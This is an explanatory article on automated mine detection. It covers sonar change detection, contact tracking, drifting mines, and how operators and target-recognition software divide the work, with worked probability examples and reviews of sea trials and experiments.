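A more sensitive comparison also uses the phase of the echoes, which is the returning sound wave's position in its cycle. It can detect the movement of sand grains, but currents and burrowing animals also move them. *Challenges of automated change detection in repeat-pass synthetic aperture sonar imagery* cites research suggesting that on shallow sand the method may work only when surveys are no more than a day apart. It also needs the images aligned to about an eighth of a pixel. FFI's program uses brightness alone, which needs alignment to about one pixel, or 4 centimetres, and can tolerate gaps of years between surveys.

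### The trial at Bonassola

Midtgaard tested the program in September 2014, during a NATO exercise off the Ligurian coast of Italy. An uncrewed HUGIN vehicle with a synthetic aperture sonar surveyed a bay of about 1 by 2.8 kilometres. The seabed had sand ripples, seagrass and rocks near the shore and smooth sediment farther out. The team then laid six dummy mines, two mine-sized rocks and two dummy diver's bottles along two ropes, each with an iron weight at its end. The vehicle resurveyed parts of the bay one and three days after the first survey.

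| | Repeat after 1 day | Repeat after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mine-sized objects found, of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Iron weights found, of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottles found, of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms in single passes | 53 | 187 |
| False alarms after combining passes | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the earlier images from the new ones removed most of the false alarms in two example scenes. The matched filter made 22 detections on the new images alone, only two of which were objects the team had laid. It made three on the difference images: the same two objects and one false alarm, probably an abandoned fishing net that currents had rearranged.

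Most of the remaining single-pass false alarms seemed to be fish. A tight school close to the bottom can be as large as a mine and cast a shadow just behind its echo. Subtraction cannot remove it because the fish are new to the scene. A school present on one pass had usually gone by the next, so the program removed these false alarms by requiring at least two detections and a combined confidence above 0.5 before reporting an object.

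This rule also discarded four correct detections of small objects (some of the bottles and one of the weights). It would discard a mine too if only one pass covered the mine, or if the mine showed up on only one of several passes. This was not a risk for the mine-sized objects in this trial, because the program detected them on 69 of 70 views. The one miss was where the old and new images barely overlapped.

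Eight objects are still too few to establish a detection rate. A system that finds only 69% of such objects would find all eight about one time in twenty, and the second repeat survey used the same eight, so it did not enlarge the sample. The small sample also makes the confidence threshold hard to judge. The single false alarm had a confidence of 0.58 and the least certain mine-sized object had 0.96. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have removed the false alarm and kept every mine-sized object, but choosing it would have required seeing the scores first.

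The mine-sized objects also included two rocks. A change detector should mark new rocks, but an operator would still have had to reject them. Each repeat survey would have given the operator ten marks, six of them dummy mines. Midtgaard measured only the software's output, so the trial does not show how many of the ten an operator would have judged correctly. According to *Improvements to Automated Change Detection Tools for SAS Images* (2022), navies still lacked in-service review tools designed for change detection.

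### What a looser setting costs

Erdmann and Groen (2019), in *Image-based change detection to reduce false alarms*, give the false alarm density at two detection rates, with and without an earlier image. They work for the German sonar maker ATLAS ELEKTRONIK. Their data came from another vehicle, which ran the same survey over rippled sand three times at a NATO trial in 2014, first with no objects and then twice with different sets of seven mine-like objects. The figures below are false alarms per square kilometre for the better of their two detectors.

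| Image searched | 90% of objects detected | 95% of objects detected |
|---|---|---|
| New image alone | 6,200 | 14,000 |
| Difference image | 650 | 780 |
| Difference image, badly defocused | 8,700 | 12,000 |

Raising detection from 90% to 95% added 7,800 false alarms per square kilometre with the new image alone, but 130 with the difference image. An earlier survey therefore removes clutter at a fixed setting and also greatly reduces the number of false alarms added when the threshold is lowered to catch mines that are harder to detect.

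The totals are very high because the researchers deliberately used simple detectors, and they say the company's own ATR software does much better. That software might also benefit less from the method, since it presumably rejects some of the same clutter. Their template was the average image of the same objects they were testing for, which inflates the results. Their main claim, a reduction of up to 40 times, matches the result for the cruder detector, while the better one improved by a factor of about 10 to 18.

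The bottom row shows that blur can remove the benefit. The researchers blurred the images by adding errors to the estimate of the vehicle's sideways motion. A slight blur raised the number of false alarms at 90% detection from 650 to 1,100. With the worst blur, subtracting the old image was no better than ignoring it.

A longer gap between surveys has a similar effect. Midtgaard and colleagues compared images of a muddy seabed near Horten in Norway taken two days and ten years apart. After two days, most of the background cancelled out. After ten years, the wreck and debris were still in place, but the fine texture of the mud had changed completely and filled the difference image. One large piece of debris that had turned round still stood out. In a seagrass meadow off Elba, the program aligned images taken a year apart well enough to reveal where divers or a crew had removed a car wheel.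 The FFI team says it may be better to search the new image alone if the difference image contains more clutter than the new one.

A second filter can remove some of the unwanted changes. Steiniger, Schroder and Stoppe, in *Reducing the false alarm rate*, trained a neural network to sort changes in side-scan images into objects and non-objects. In their most complex scenario, the network produced 57.5% fewer false alarms than another filtering method.

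### How well people compare two images

Barrett tested how well people could spot new objects on the seabed, as a benchmark for such software. He gave ten pairs of side-scan images to students at the school and members of the public, and 31 people returned them. Each pair showed an "old" seabed and the same seabed with two more objects, which the participants had to circle. The old images held between 1 and 34 pieces of clutter in an area of 150 by 90 metres. Some people compared a given pair side by side on paper, and others laid one image over the other on a transparent sheet. The overlay made no clear difference.

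Size affected detection the most. Participants found a lobster trap, 1.1 metres across and 45 centimetres high, 87% of the time. They found a cement block and a crab pot, which were lower and cast much smaller shadows, only about a third of the time.

The share of new objects that people found did not rise or fall steadily with clutter. It was 58% at the lowest clutter level, 89% at the third, 61% at the fourth, 87% at the fifth and 52% at the highest. Barrett suggests that people paid more attention when an image looked harder. But he chose the new objects at random, with only two in each image, so people would find a large share at any level that happened to include the lobster trap, whatever the clutter.

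In some pairs he shrank the new image to 75% of its size, as if the sonar had flown higher. The detection rate for the middle-sized object rose, which he had not expected. In others he turned the sonar's track by 90 degrees, and people found the largest object noticeably less often. He made all these changes in Microsoft Paint, pasting in pictures of objects. In a real second survey the shadows would also change length and direction, so the comparison would probably be harder.

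Some participants found almost everything and others almost nothing. A statistical model based on the images and the order in which people saw them was wrong 39% of the time about whether a participant would find an object. Adding the participant's identity cut the error rate to 16%, or to 24% on data Barrett had not used to fit the model. He concluded that mine warfare planners, who usually calculate detection from the sonar and the seabed, should also allow for the individual operator.

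The study counted only hits, so a participant who circled every object on the page would have scored 100%. Because a high score could reflect either skill at detecting targets or a readiness to mark objects, the study cannot show whether software with a given false alarm density is better than a person. The participants were also not a sample of trained sonar operators.

### Following a contact from pulse to pulse

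Location can also help within a single mission. A forward-looking sonar covers the area ahead of a ship or vehicle with every pulse, so the same object appears in many successive images. Suppose the ship moves at 3 metres a second and the sonar shows a contact 200 metres ahead and 50 metres to the right. One second later, a fixed object should be 197 metres ahead and still 50 metres to the right. If the contact is there, the software adds the new detection to the contact's track. A fish swimming across at 1 metre a second is 5 metres from the predicted position after five seconds, and random noise rarely appears at the predicted position twice.

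The prediction depends on knowing the ship's motion. A one-degree error in the ship's heading moves the expected position of that contact by about 3.6 metres, so the software has to accept detections within some distance of the prediction. It loses track of real mines if that distance is too small and accepts fish as contacts if it is too large.

Once the software can follow a contact, it can require repeated detections before reporting it. Suppose it marks a mine on 80% of pulses and a given piece of clutter on 5%, and reports only contacts that it marks on at least three pulses out of five. If the pulses are independent, the chance of marking the mine exactly three times is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. The chances of marking it four and five times are 41.0% and 32.8%, so the total chance of reporting the mine is 94%. The same calculation gives about a 0.1% chance of reporting the clutter.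 The rule therefore improves both error rates, which changing the threshold on a single image cannot do.

Choosing how many detections to require still means trading missed detections against false alarms. Requiring only two in five would raise detection from 94% to 99%, but it would also raise false alarms roughly twentyfold, from about 0.1% to 2.3%.

In practice the pulses are often not independent. A rock shaped like a mine looks like one on every pulse, and a half-buried mine may be faint on every pulse. Five pulses in quick succession also show the object from almost the same angle, through the same water. If 1% of clutter objects cause a false detection on every pulse, and the rest do so just often enough to keep the average at 5%, a three-in-five rule lets through about 1.1% of clutter, about nine times the figure for independent pulses. If one mine in ten never shows up, detection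 falls from 94% to 89%. A second approach from another direction helps more than five extra pulses on the same course.

*Automatic Target Recognition for Mine Countermeasure Missions Using Forward-Looking Sonar Data* (2022) describes a system that keeps a probability for each place on a map of the seabed instead of counting to three detections. It combines detections at nearby positions and filters out false ones. A detection can trigger a manoeuvre to map the object more closely. The tests used simulations and data from past exercises.

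In a simple version of such a map, three detections may still be weak evidence. If one square in a thousand contains a mine, then with the rates above, each detection multiplies the odds of a mine rather than clutter by 16, and each pulse without a detection cuts them to about a fifth. After three detections in five pulses, the chance of a mine in that square is only about 15%. After five detections in five pulses, it is over 99%, again assuming the pulses are independent.

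US Navy laboratories have tried neural networks for the same job. Sledge, Toole and colleagues (2021), in *External-Memory Networks for Low-Shot Learning of Targets in Forward-Looking-Sonar Imagery*, use one network to align successive images and identify the object by a vote among the labels from each image. This generally improved detection and recognition. Their method can follow moving objects from a nearly stationary sonar, or nearly stationary objects from a moving one. If an object matches nothing in the system's memory, the system labels it as unknown so that a person can examine and label it.

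### Moored mines

A moored mine moves around its anchor with the current. If a 30-metre cable leans 10 degrees, the case sits about 5 metres to one side of the anchor, and when the tide turns it may sit 5 metres to the other side. It looks fixed over a few sonar pulses, but two surveys at different states of the tide can place it 10 metres apart. Software that matches contacts within 5 metres would then report a known buoy on a long cable as new, which wastes the operator's time. Allowing 10 metres more for every contact would avoid this, but would risk dismissing more new mines on the bottom.

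Near the surface, waves also move the case from one moment to the next, and a rule that discards moving contacts as fish might discard the mine as well. (The US Navy has a helicopter-borne laser for mines at this depth.)

FFI's seabed filter has a related weakness. At Bonassola it ignored two small schools of fish higher above the bottom because their shadows fell too far behind their echoes. It would probably ignore the case of a moored mine for the same reason, though it might find the anchor.

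### Drifting mines among waves

An earlier survey is no help against a drifting mine, which may enter a lane within hours of its being found clear. The problem has become urgent in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Storms and currents can tear moored mines loose and carry them long distances, according to the Ukrainian Navy in *В Черном море у Одессы обезврежена дрейфующая мина*, a report on a mine destroyed near Odesa in July 2026. By October 2026 the countries around the sea had neutralised 161 mines, including 133 neutralised by Ukraine, according to Romanian defence ministry figures in RBC-Ukraine's *У Чорному морі з початку війни знешкоджено понад 160 хв*.

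Minehunting sonars have trouble with floating mines because they mostly point down and the moving surface clutters their images. According to *An Evaluation of Pixel-Based Methods for the Detection of Floating Objects* (2010), human lookouts were the only reliable way to detect floating mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and crews had to approach every possible mine carefully to identify it by eye. The paper tests infrared cameras as a replacement for lookouts. From a camera 10 metres above the water, a calm sea 500 metres away acts almost as a mirror for the cold sky near the horizon, so a mine at the temperature of the water stands out as warm. When the sea is even slightly rough, the fronts of the waves face the camera, which detects their own warmth, and the image fills with patches as bright as the mine and about the same size.

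Movement can still distinguish mines from waves, because the visible front of a wave travels across the surface while a mine bobs up and down and drifts more slowly. The paper compares programs that learn how each pixel normally behaves and mark departures from it. One, ViBe, keeps 20 past values for each pixel and treats a new value as background if it is close to at least two of them. ViBe and another program that models movement over time did significantly better than older methods. A ship at 10 knots covers 500 metres in just over a minute and a half, so an operator would have little time to check each mark.

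Drones can search farther ahead, but mines look tiny from the air. NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy, has photographed test mines from drones to train AI models. From 100 metres up, a mine is a black dot a few pixels wide, and reflections and changing light make it harder to pick out, according to CMRE's *Getting the Drift*. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) explains that neural networks have particular difficulty with such small objects because they repeatedly shrink the image during processing, which can erase the object, while the early layers that still contain it also respond to ripples and glare.

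CMRE took its drones to sea for five days in December 2024. *NATO's CMRE develops AI-enhanced capability for detecting drifting mines* (Willett) describes two planned uses: a long-range drone that checks reported mines from shore, and a drone that watches the water around a ship. The Belgian Royal Military Academy ran a project with industry and the Belgian Navy in 2023 and 2024 because existing mine countermeasures were poorly suited to drifting mines. Neither CMRE's account nor the academy's project page, RMA's *Drifting Mines*, gives a probability of detection or a false alarm rate, although the Belgian project was meant to measure detection performance. Without those figures, a navy cannot tell how many waves mistaken for mines an operator would have to reject for each mine found.

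Munteanu, Moina and colleagues (2022), in *Sea Mine Detection Framework Using YOLO, SSD and EfficientDet Deep Learning Models*, report high accuracy for camera images of floating mines. But because real photographs were scarce, they made many of their images by pasting mines onto pictures of water, so the results are poor evidence of performance in a rough sea.

Radar does not need daylight, but it detects waves as well as mines. *High-resolution radar scattering characteristics of a disturbed sea surface and floating debris*, a study from 1977, found that an echo from the sea surface at any one spot lasted only a second or two. Requiring repeated detections several seconds apart should therefore rule out many waves. Echoes from five radar pulses within one second could all come from the same wave. More recently, *X-Band Radar Detection of Small Garbage Islands in Different Sea State Conditions*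 calculated detection and false alarm probabilities for patches of floating litter, with trials in calm and rough water. A single mine, mostly under water, may reflect radar quite differently.

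## Dividing the images between operator and machine: the NATO and Belgian sea trials

An underwater vehicle can bring back more sonar images than one person can study closely. Software narrows them down by searching for shapes, changes or movement, but a navy still has to decide which images the operator looks at and which answer to use when the operator and the software disagree.

### Two ways of combining the answers

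Suppose the operator and the software would each find 90% of the mines if they worked alone, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the operator sees only what the software marks, both have to recognise a mine before anyone acts on it:

P(both) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If either of them may raise a contact, the search misses a mine only when both miss it:

P(either) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99

False alarms can be calculated the same way. In an invented search of 1,000 images, 20 contain a mine. The software wrongly marks 10% of the other images, and the operator would wrongly accept 5% of them. The times below assume ten seconds per image, the figure for an experienced operator in *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020).

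| Arrangement | Operator's time | Mines found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | none | 90% | 98 |
| Operator alone | 167 min | 90% | 49 |
| Operator reviews marked images only | 19 min | 81% | 5 |
| The same, with a lower software threshold | 69 min | 88% | 20 |
| Either may raise a contact | 167 min | 99% | 142 |

In the fourth row, the software marks 98% of the mines and 40% of the other images. The operator works 50 minutes longer, and the search finds 88% of the mines instead of 81%. Lowering the threshold further could not raise that share above 90%, because this operator rejects one in ten of the mines that the software marks.

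Both 0.81 and 0.99 depend on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose instead that one mine in ten is half buried, and that the operator and the software both miss all of those and find all the rest. Each still finds 90% alone, but together they also find 90% under either arrangement. In general, P(both) and P(either) add up to the sum of the two separate rates, here 1.8, so shared mistakes raise P(both) by as much as they lower P(either). When the operator reviews only marked images, shared mistakes about clutter also let more false alarms through. If the operator and the software mistake the same rocks for mines, as many as 49 false alarms could get through instead of 5.

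The software's marks may also change the operator's answer. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested this in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* with 12 expert analysts of synthetic aperture radar images, which resemble synthetic aperture sonar images but show the ground from the air. When the marks were more reliable, the analysts found more targets and also raised more false alarms.

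This looks like a change in the analysts' own threshold. Suppose the operator in the invented search trusts the marks enough to accept 95% of the marked mines and 10% of the marked clutter. The search then finds 86% of the mines instead of 81%, and false alarms rise from 5 to 10. Neither the software nor the operator's ability to tell mines from clutter has improved, and a navy that had measured the operator and the software separately would have mispredicted both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

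### Operator effort in the NATO trial

*On human perception and automatic target recognition* (Williams, Couillard and Dugelay, 2014), from NATO's CMRE, tested several ways of dividing the work between operator and machine, using sonar data from a real mine-search exercise and people acting as the operators. It plotted recognition performance against the effort each division required of the operator.

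The best arrangement can depend on how much operator effort is available, so a single detection rate for each arrangement is not enough to compare them. In the invented search, an operator with 19 minutes and no software gets through 116 of the 1,000 images and finds about 10% of the mines, compared with 81% if the operator spends that time on the marked images. With 167 minutes, an operator can look at every image and find 90%, more than by stopping after the marked images.

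The graph also shows that a navy could benefit from changing only the order of the images. If the operator reviews the marked images first and then the unmarked ones for as long as time allows, the search reaches 81% after 19 minutes, about 86% after an hour and a half, and 90% at the end. This order never does worse than random order, and it does far better if the commander cuts the review short.

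Williams and colleagues say their strategies could be adopted immediately in systems that have no automation, with minimal cost, effort and risk, and would still improve performance considerably. They also expect this to make navies more willing to accept further automation later. That seems plausible, since an operator who still makes the decisions can learn where the software fails.

Using people in the test was important because testing the software alone would not measure its benefit to the operator. Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, point out that many things affect an image analyst's performance, so a test has to isolate the difference that the software's help makes. If the assisted operators happened to receive images taken in clearer water, for example, the test would overstate the software's benefit.

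### What people and software each do better

Dividing the work between operator and machine makes most sense if they have different strengths. Ryan Kastner, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection* (2015) that computers are very good at finding subtle but mathematically precise patterns, while people reason more holistically about a picture. Kastner's former student Chris Barngrover adds that software "doesn't get tired or stressed".

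If eight mine-like contacts lie evenly spaced in a straight line, an operator looking at the whole image might well recognise a string of fishing traps. A detector that classifies each contact in a small window cannot, because the other seven lie outside the window. However, the detector measures shadows the same way at the end of the day as at the start.

Direct comparisons between operators and machines have had mixed results. In the 1990s, AMDAC outperformed an expert operator on one collection of side-scan images. In *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images*, Chacko and Grabert (2024) trained a neural network to sort images by whether they contained a mine-like object, and compared it with an experienced operator doing the same task. The network took a fraction of a second per image but had a higher false positive rate.

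The network may only have had a looser threshold, rather than being a worse judge of sonar images. A fairer test would adjust the threshold until the network raised as many false alarms as the operator, then count the mines each found. It would also need several operators, because people differed widely in Barrett's test of matching old and new seabed images. Chacko and Grabert, who work for the Australian company Nova Systems, found that more and better training images seemed to improve the network, so their result partly depends on how much data they had.

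Even a network that performs worse on average than the operator could be useful if it finds mines that the operator misses. The testers would have to record which mines each one missed, because the two overall rates don't show whether both missed the same mines.

### Dividing by seabed off the Belgian coast

A navy can divide the images by seabed if software does well on flat sand and badly among ripples. Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, tried this at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The side-scan and synthetic aperture sonar images came from mine countermeasures exercises on the Belgian continental shelf, between the Thornton Bank and the Goote Bank. Tellez used a map of how difficult the seabed made it to recognise objects to divide the images between expert operators and classification software.

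The map used lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly a texture fills space. The usual calculation slides a box over the image, adds up the brightness inside it at each position, and divides the average of the squared totals by the square of the average total. If four boxes on smooth sand each have a total of 4, the lacunarity is 16/16, or 1. If four boxes on a patchy bottom have totals of 0, 8, 0 and 8, the average is still 4, but the average square is 32, so the lacunarity is 32/16, or 2. The result depends on the size of the box, because a box that covers several ripples averages them out.

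To see what such a division could save, suppose 700 of the 1,000 images show flat sand and 300 show ripples, with mines spread evenly among them. The operator and the software each find 90% of the mines on sand, but among ripples the operator finds 80% and the software 60%.

| Arrangement | Operator's time | All mines found | Mines among ripples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software judges everything | none | 81% | 60% |
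| Operator judges everything | 167 min | 87% | 80% |
| Software judges sand, operator judges ripples | 50 min | 87% | 80% |

The division matches the operator's detection rate in under a third of the time. It also removes most of the advantage an enemy would gain by laying every mine among the ripples. However, nobody reviews the software's decisions on flat sand. If the navy wants a person to confirm every contact, the operator has to check the marks on sand too, which takes about 13 more minutes at the false alarm rate used earlier. The operator rejects most of those false alarms but also some real mines, so the share of all mines found falls from 87% to about 81%.

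Those savings also depend on the map's accuracy. If the map labels a rippled area as easy, the software judges that area without the operator and misses 40% of the mines there. An operator who sees only difficult images may also perform worse than one who sees a mixture, so a navy should measure the operator's 80% figure again under the new arrangement before relying on it.

A second paper by the same researcher, *Underwater threat recognition* (Lopera Tellez, 2019), tested several strategies on images from the same shelf, where the team had placed targets. It considered resolution as well as seabed, dividing the images into three groups with pixels up to 5 centimetres across, from 5 to 10 centimetres, and above 10. A mine 2 metres long and half a metre wide covers about 400 pixels at 5 centimetres but only 100 at 10 and 25 at 20, so the coarsest images give both the operator and the software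 little detail about its shape.

Both papers conclude that the operator should be an integral part of the recognition process and that software can extend and complement what people do. These conclusions support the general idea of dividing the work. The academy's later project, *Automatic, small-scale sea-floor characterization from high-resolution sonar data*, ran from 2021 to 2025 with partners including CMRE. It aimed to make the seabed information available sooner by feeding it into the recognition software in real time.

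### What the operator sees, and when

Each arrangement also depends on whether the display lets the operator see unmarked images, which is often determined by where the software runs. SeeByte's *ATR System*, a product page from the Edinburgh company, describes software that assists post-mission analysis, the review of recorded data after the vehicle has returned. The page lists the US, British, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies as customers. After a mission, the operator can look anywhere in the recording. While the vehicle is still under water, it can usually send back only a little data, so the operator may have to judge a few small pictures chosen by the software.

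*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) tracked people's eyes as they searched images with help from a neural network, which let the researchers separate targets that people never looked at from targets that they looked at but failed to recognise. Marks on a full image can help more with the first kind of miss, by drawing the operator's eye to a mine in a neglected corner. They help less when the operator has already looked at the mine and taken it for a rock, unless the operator trusts the software enough to reconsider. The researchers argue that the marks' influence depends on both the searcher's skill and the system's, so the same software could help a novice and make little difference to an expert.

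The display can also include the software's score. With only a plain mark, a contact that scored 0.52 looks the same as one that scored 0.95, and knowing the difference helps an operator who has little time. But the score is usually based on the same echo and shadow that the operator sees. If a rock casts a very mine-like shadow, a high score adds little evidence, and an operator who treats it as independent confirmation will be too confident.

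The operator can judge each image before seeing the machine's mark, so that the mark cannot influence the first answer, and can then revise that answer after seeing it. This takes longer because the operator has to look at all 1,000 images instead of only the 116 marked ones. A navy could do this with just a sample of images, to measure how often the marks change operators' answers and whether those changes are improvements.

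Then there is the order of the contacts. It seems natural to give the operator the most doubtful contacts first, but those are not the contacts with a 50% chance of being a mine. Suppose that missing a mine costs 20 times as much as inspecting a harmless object. For a contact that has probability p of being a mine, the expected cost of dismissing it is 20p, and the expected cost of sending a vehicle to inspect it is 1 − p. These are equal when

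p = 1/21, or about 4.8%.

A check by an operator who is always right prevents the software's mistakes, which are either needless inspections or missed mines. If a miss costs 20 times as much as an inspection, the software would order an inspection for a contact with a 50% chance of being a mine, and the check would save half an inspection on average. For a contact with a 5% chance, the check would save 0.95 of an inspection. The software would dismiss a contact with a 1% chance, and checking it would save the equivalent of 0.2 of an inspection. The operator should therefore start with contacts that are probably harmless but too risky to dismiss, which here means those with about a 5% chance of being mines. If a miss costs 100 times as much as an inspection, that figure falls to about 1%.

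This works only if the scores correspond to actual probabilities. Guerneve and Mignotte found that networks trained on simulated mines can give real mines lower scores, which would put some of them near the bottom of the operator's list.

### Reading brain signals from quickly viewed images

If false alarms are a problem because they take up the operator's time, faster viewing should allow a lower detection threshold. Barngrover and colleagues (2015), in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, tried to speed up the operator with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Volunteers watched small sonar images at five per second without pressing any button. The system gave each image an interest score based on the change in brain activity that follows seeing something interesting, without decoding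 what the volunteer saw. This signal differs between people, so the system was first trained on each volunteer's responses to 25 blocks of 100 images containing known targets.

The test set had 450 side-scan images containing 150 dummy mines that the US Navy had placed in San Diego Bay. A Haar cascade, the kind of detector Daniell used, searched the images first. It tends to respond several times around a real object, so the researchers made it stricter by requiring more neighbouring responses before it passed an image on.

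| Neighbouring responses required | Mines found by software | False alarms per km² | Images without a mine passed to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 146 | 4,238 |
| 2 | 96% | 28 | 727 |
| 4 | 90% | 11 | 281 |

Relaxing the requirement from four responses to two let the system find nine more mines but gave the viewer 446 more images without mines. Relaxing it from two to none let the system find three more mines but added 3,511 images without mines. At five images a second, a person can view 3,511 images in about 12 minutes, which is a short time to spend on finding three more mines if the person can tell them from the clutter.

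With the software at its loosest setting, none of the 13 volunteers who took part did better overall than the software alone, although many removed some false alarms without losing many mines. One cut false alarms by about 50 per square kilometre. At the strictest setting, two of five volunteers clearly outperformed the software, but the software had already rejected a tenth of the mines.

People lose concentration in rapid viewing when targets are too rare or too common, so the researchers aimed for mines in about 4% of the images. At the stricter settings, mines were too common, so the researchers added images they knew were empty, which made up 2,985 of the 3,400 images in the strictest run. In a real search, nobody knows the share of mines in advance. Barngrover and colleagues suggest estimating it from past missions and repeating the run with more empty images if too many images get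 a strong response.

The added images make the settings hard to compare. Many were easier than the clutter that had fooled the software, which may have helped the volunteers pick out the mines. The five volunteers in the strictest run were also different from those in the other two runs, and ability varied a great deal. So the better results at that setting do not prove that a strict first stage is best.

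Preselection did work better than showing everything. Six volunteers did poorly when shown the sonar images simply cut into 16 pieces, since they had a fifth of a second to find a mine that could be anywhere in a fairly large picture. The software's selections were much smaller and had the suspicious object near the middle. *Enhancing target detection using a hybrid human-computer system* (Hild, Pavel and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed using software to bring targets closer to the centre of rapidly displayed images, because how well people perform depends partly on how far off-centre the target is. The drawback of cropping is that it removes most of the surroundings, and Kastner's argument for using people at all was that they see the big picture.

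In a last experiment, the researchers trained another classifier on both the software's measurements and the brain-based interest scores of five or six volunteers. It outperformed the software alone and the best single volunteer working with the software. The interest scores may explain only part of the improvement, because the new classifier had also trained on half of the San Diego images, and the researchers did not compare it with one trained on those images without the scores. Using this classifier would also require five or six people to watch every selected image. For a navy short of operators, it would be worth testing whether the same people could do better by looking at the images at normal speed.

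### Retraining the software during a search

Each time an operator accepts or rejects a contact, the decision also provides a labelled example from the seabed the vehicle is searching. De Bodinat and colleagues use these examples to retrain the detector during the mission. Their system retrains after every ten images, using images the operator has labelled on the current mission and, in most versions, an equal number from the original training set.

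They compared several ways of choosing those images. The simplest takes the last ten from the mission. "Hard mining" favours images on which the detector's output differed most from the label. The team's own method picks images whose seabed texture is similar to that of the latest one. To measure similarity, it cuts each image into small squares, reduces each square to numbers describing its texture, and calculates how far the numbers from one image would have to shift to match those from the other.

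The researchers tested all this on simulated images with 160 combinations of seabed and noise. A fifth of the images contained a cone, a cylinder or a wedge. The researchers had trained the detector on 49 of the easier combinations. The table gives the change in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector ranks real objects above false alarms. The score started at about 81.

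| Original training images added | Choice of mission images | One kind of seabed | Several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last ten | +2.2 | −4.0 |
| None | Hard mining | +5.5 | +0.4 |
| None | Most similar | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| Most similar | Last ten | +6.9 | +3.8 |
| Most similar | Hard mining | +7.1 | +4.9 |
| Most similar | Most similar | +6.1 | +5.3 |

Retraining on the last ten images alone made the detector worse when the seabed kept changing, probably because it adapted to a seabed the vehicle had just left. Adding original training images prevented this. In the missions with several kinds of seabed, random ones helped almost as much as similar ones, so including some original images seems to matter more than which ones are chosen.

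The system treats the operator's labels as the truth. The paper itself says that loss of focus inevitably leads to human mistakes, but the tests did not examine what happens when labels are wrong. Hard mining could be especially vulnerable, because a mine that the operator has labelled as clutter looks like a serious error by the detector. The method chooses image i with probability

p(i) = (Lᵢ + εL̄) / Σ(Lⱼ + εL̄)

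where L is the detector's error on an image, L̄ is the average error, and ε controls how evenly the method chooses. Suppose nine images have an error of 0.1 and a tenth, with a wrong label, has an error of 1.1. The average is 0.2. With ε at 0, the method picks the mislabelled image 55% of the time, and with ε at 1, about 33%. A random choice would pick it 10% of the time.

Even when few labels are wrong, they can include a large share of the mines. Suppose the software marks 10 mines and 90 pieces of clutter, and the operator rejects 86 pieces of clutter and one mine. Only one of the 87 rejections is wrong, but it is a tenth of the mines, and quite possibly the half-buried one that the navy had lowered the threshold to catch. Retraining on these labels then lowers the software's scores for such mines. It also makes the software's mistakes more like the operator's, which reduces the chance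 that at least one of them finds a mine from 0.99 toward 0.90.

The risk is greater if the operator sees only the contacts that the software marks. Retraining can then correct false alarms but not misses, so the false alarm density may fall while the software gradually stops marking the more difficult mines. De Bodinat and colleagues avoid this by having the operator label every image, which gives up the time the software was supposed to save.

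*Online Active Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Kriminger, Cobb and Principe, 2015) describes a method that can put a difficult contact from a side-scan image into a separate bin for outliers instead of forcing it into a known class. Once the bin holds enough similar objects, the software can build a model of the new type. This at least keeps the software from immediately treating an unfamiliar mine as an example of clutter.

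Identification by a diver or camera can correct the label of a contact the operator accepted, but a mine the operator rejected would keep its wrong label unless the navy also sent a vehicle to inspect a sample of rejected contacts.

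## Changing the false alarm rate: the Dalhousie University experiment

Lowering the software's threshold can also change how the operator behaves. In the invented search of 1,000 images, a lower threshold raised the share of mines found from 81% to 88%, but only because the operator kept judging marked images as before. A real operator who sees twice as many false marks might dismiss marks too readily or accept more of them.

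Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested this at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, with the government agency Defence Research and Development Canada. They reported the work in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021). Knocton had already presented the main findings in a thesis, *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* (2020).

### One aid at two settings

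Seventy students, about 20 years old on average, played a naval commander checking sonar images from an uncrewed submarine. They clicked on the spot where they saw a mine, or on a box labelled "NO MINE". The researchers had digitally inserted a mine, with a suitable echo, shadow and background noise, into half the images. To encourage effort, they promised ten Canadian dollars to the best quarter of the students, but they paid everyone.

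After a training block with feedback, each student completed four test blocks without feedback. Two blocks of 50 images had no ATR. In the other two, of 100 images each, a rectangle appeared wherever the ATR indicated a mine. The researchers fixed the ATR's errors in advance so that one of these blocks matched a stricter threshold and the other a looser one. Half the students knew which threshold was in use and its false alarm rate.

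| In 100 images, 50 with a mine | 12% setting | 24% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 | 45 |
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Images judged correctly | 83 | 83 |

Moving from the 12% setting to the 24% setting adds six mines and six false alarms, so the aid's accuracy stays at 83%.

### Calculating sensitivity and response bias

Two observers can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistake, so signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, describes an observer with two numbers, sensitivity and response bias. The theory assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a mine. This amount varies from image to image, following one bell-shaped curve for images without a mine and another, with a higher average, for images with one. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured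 in standard deviations. The observer answers "mine" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, and response bias describes where that cut-off lies.

Both numbers come from the hit rate H (the share of mines marked) and the false alarm rate F (the share of mine-free images marked):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the area lies. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1.

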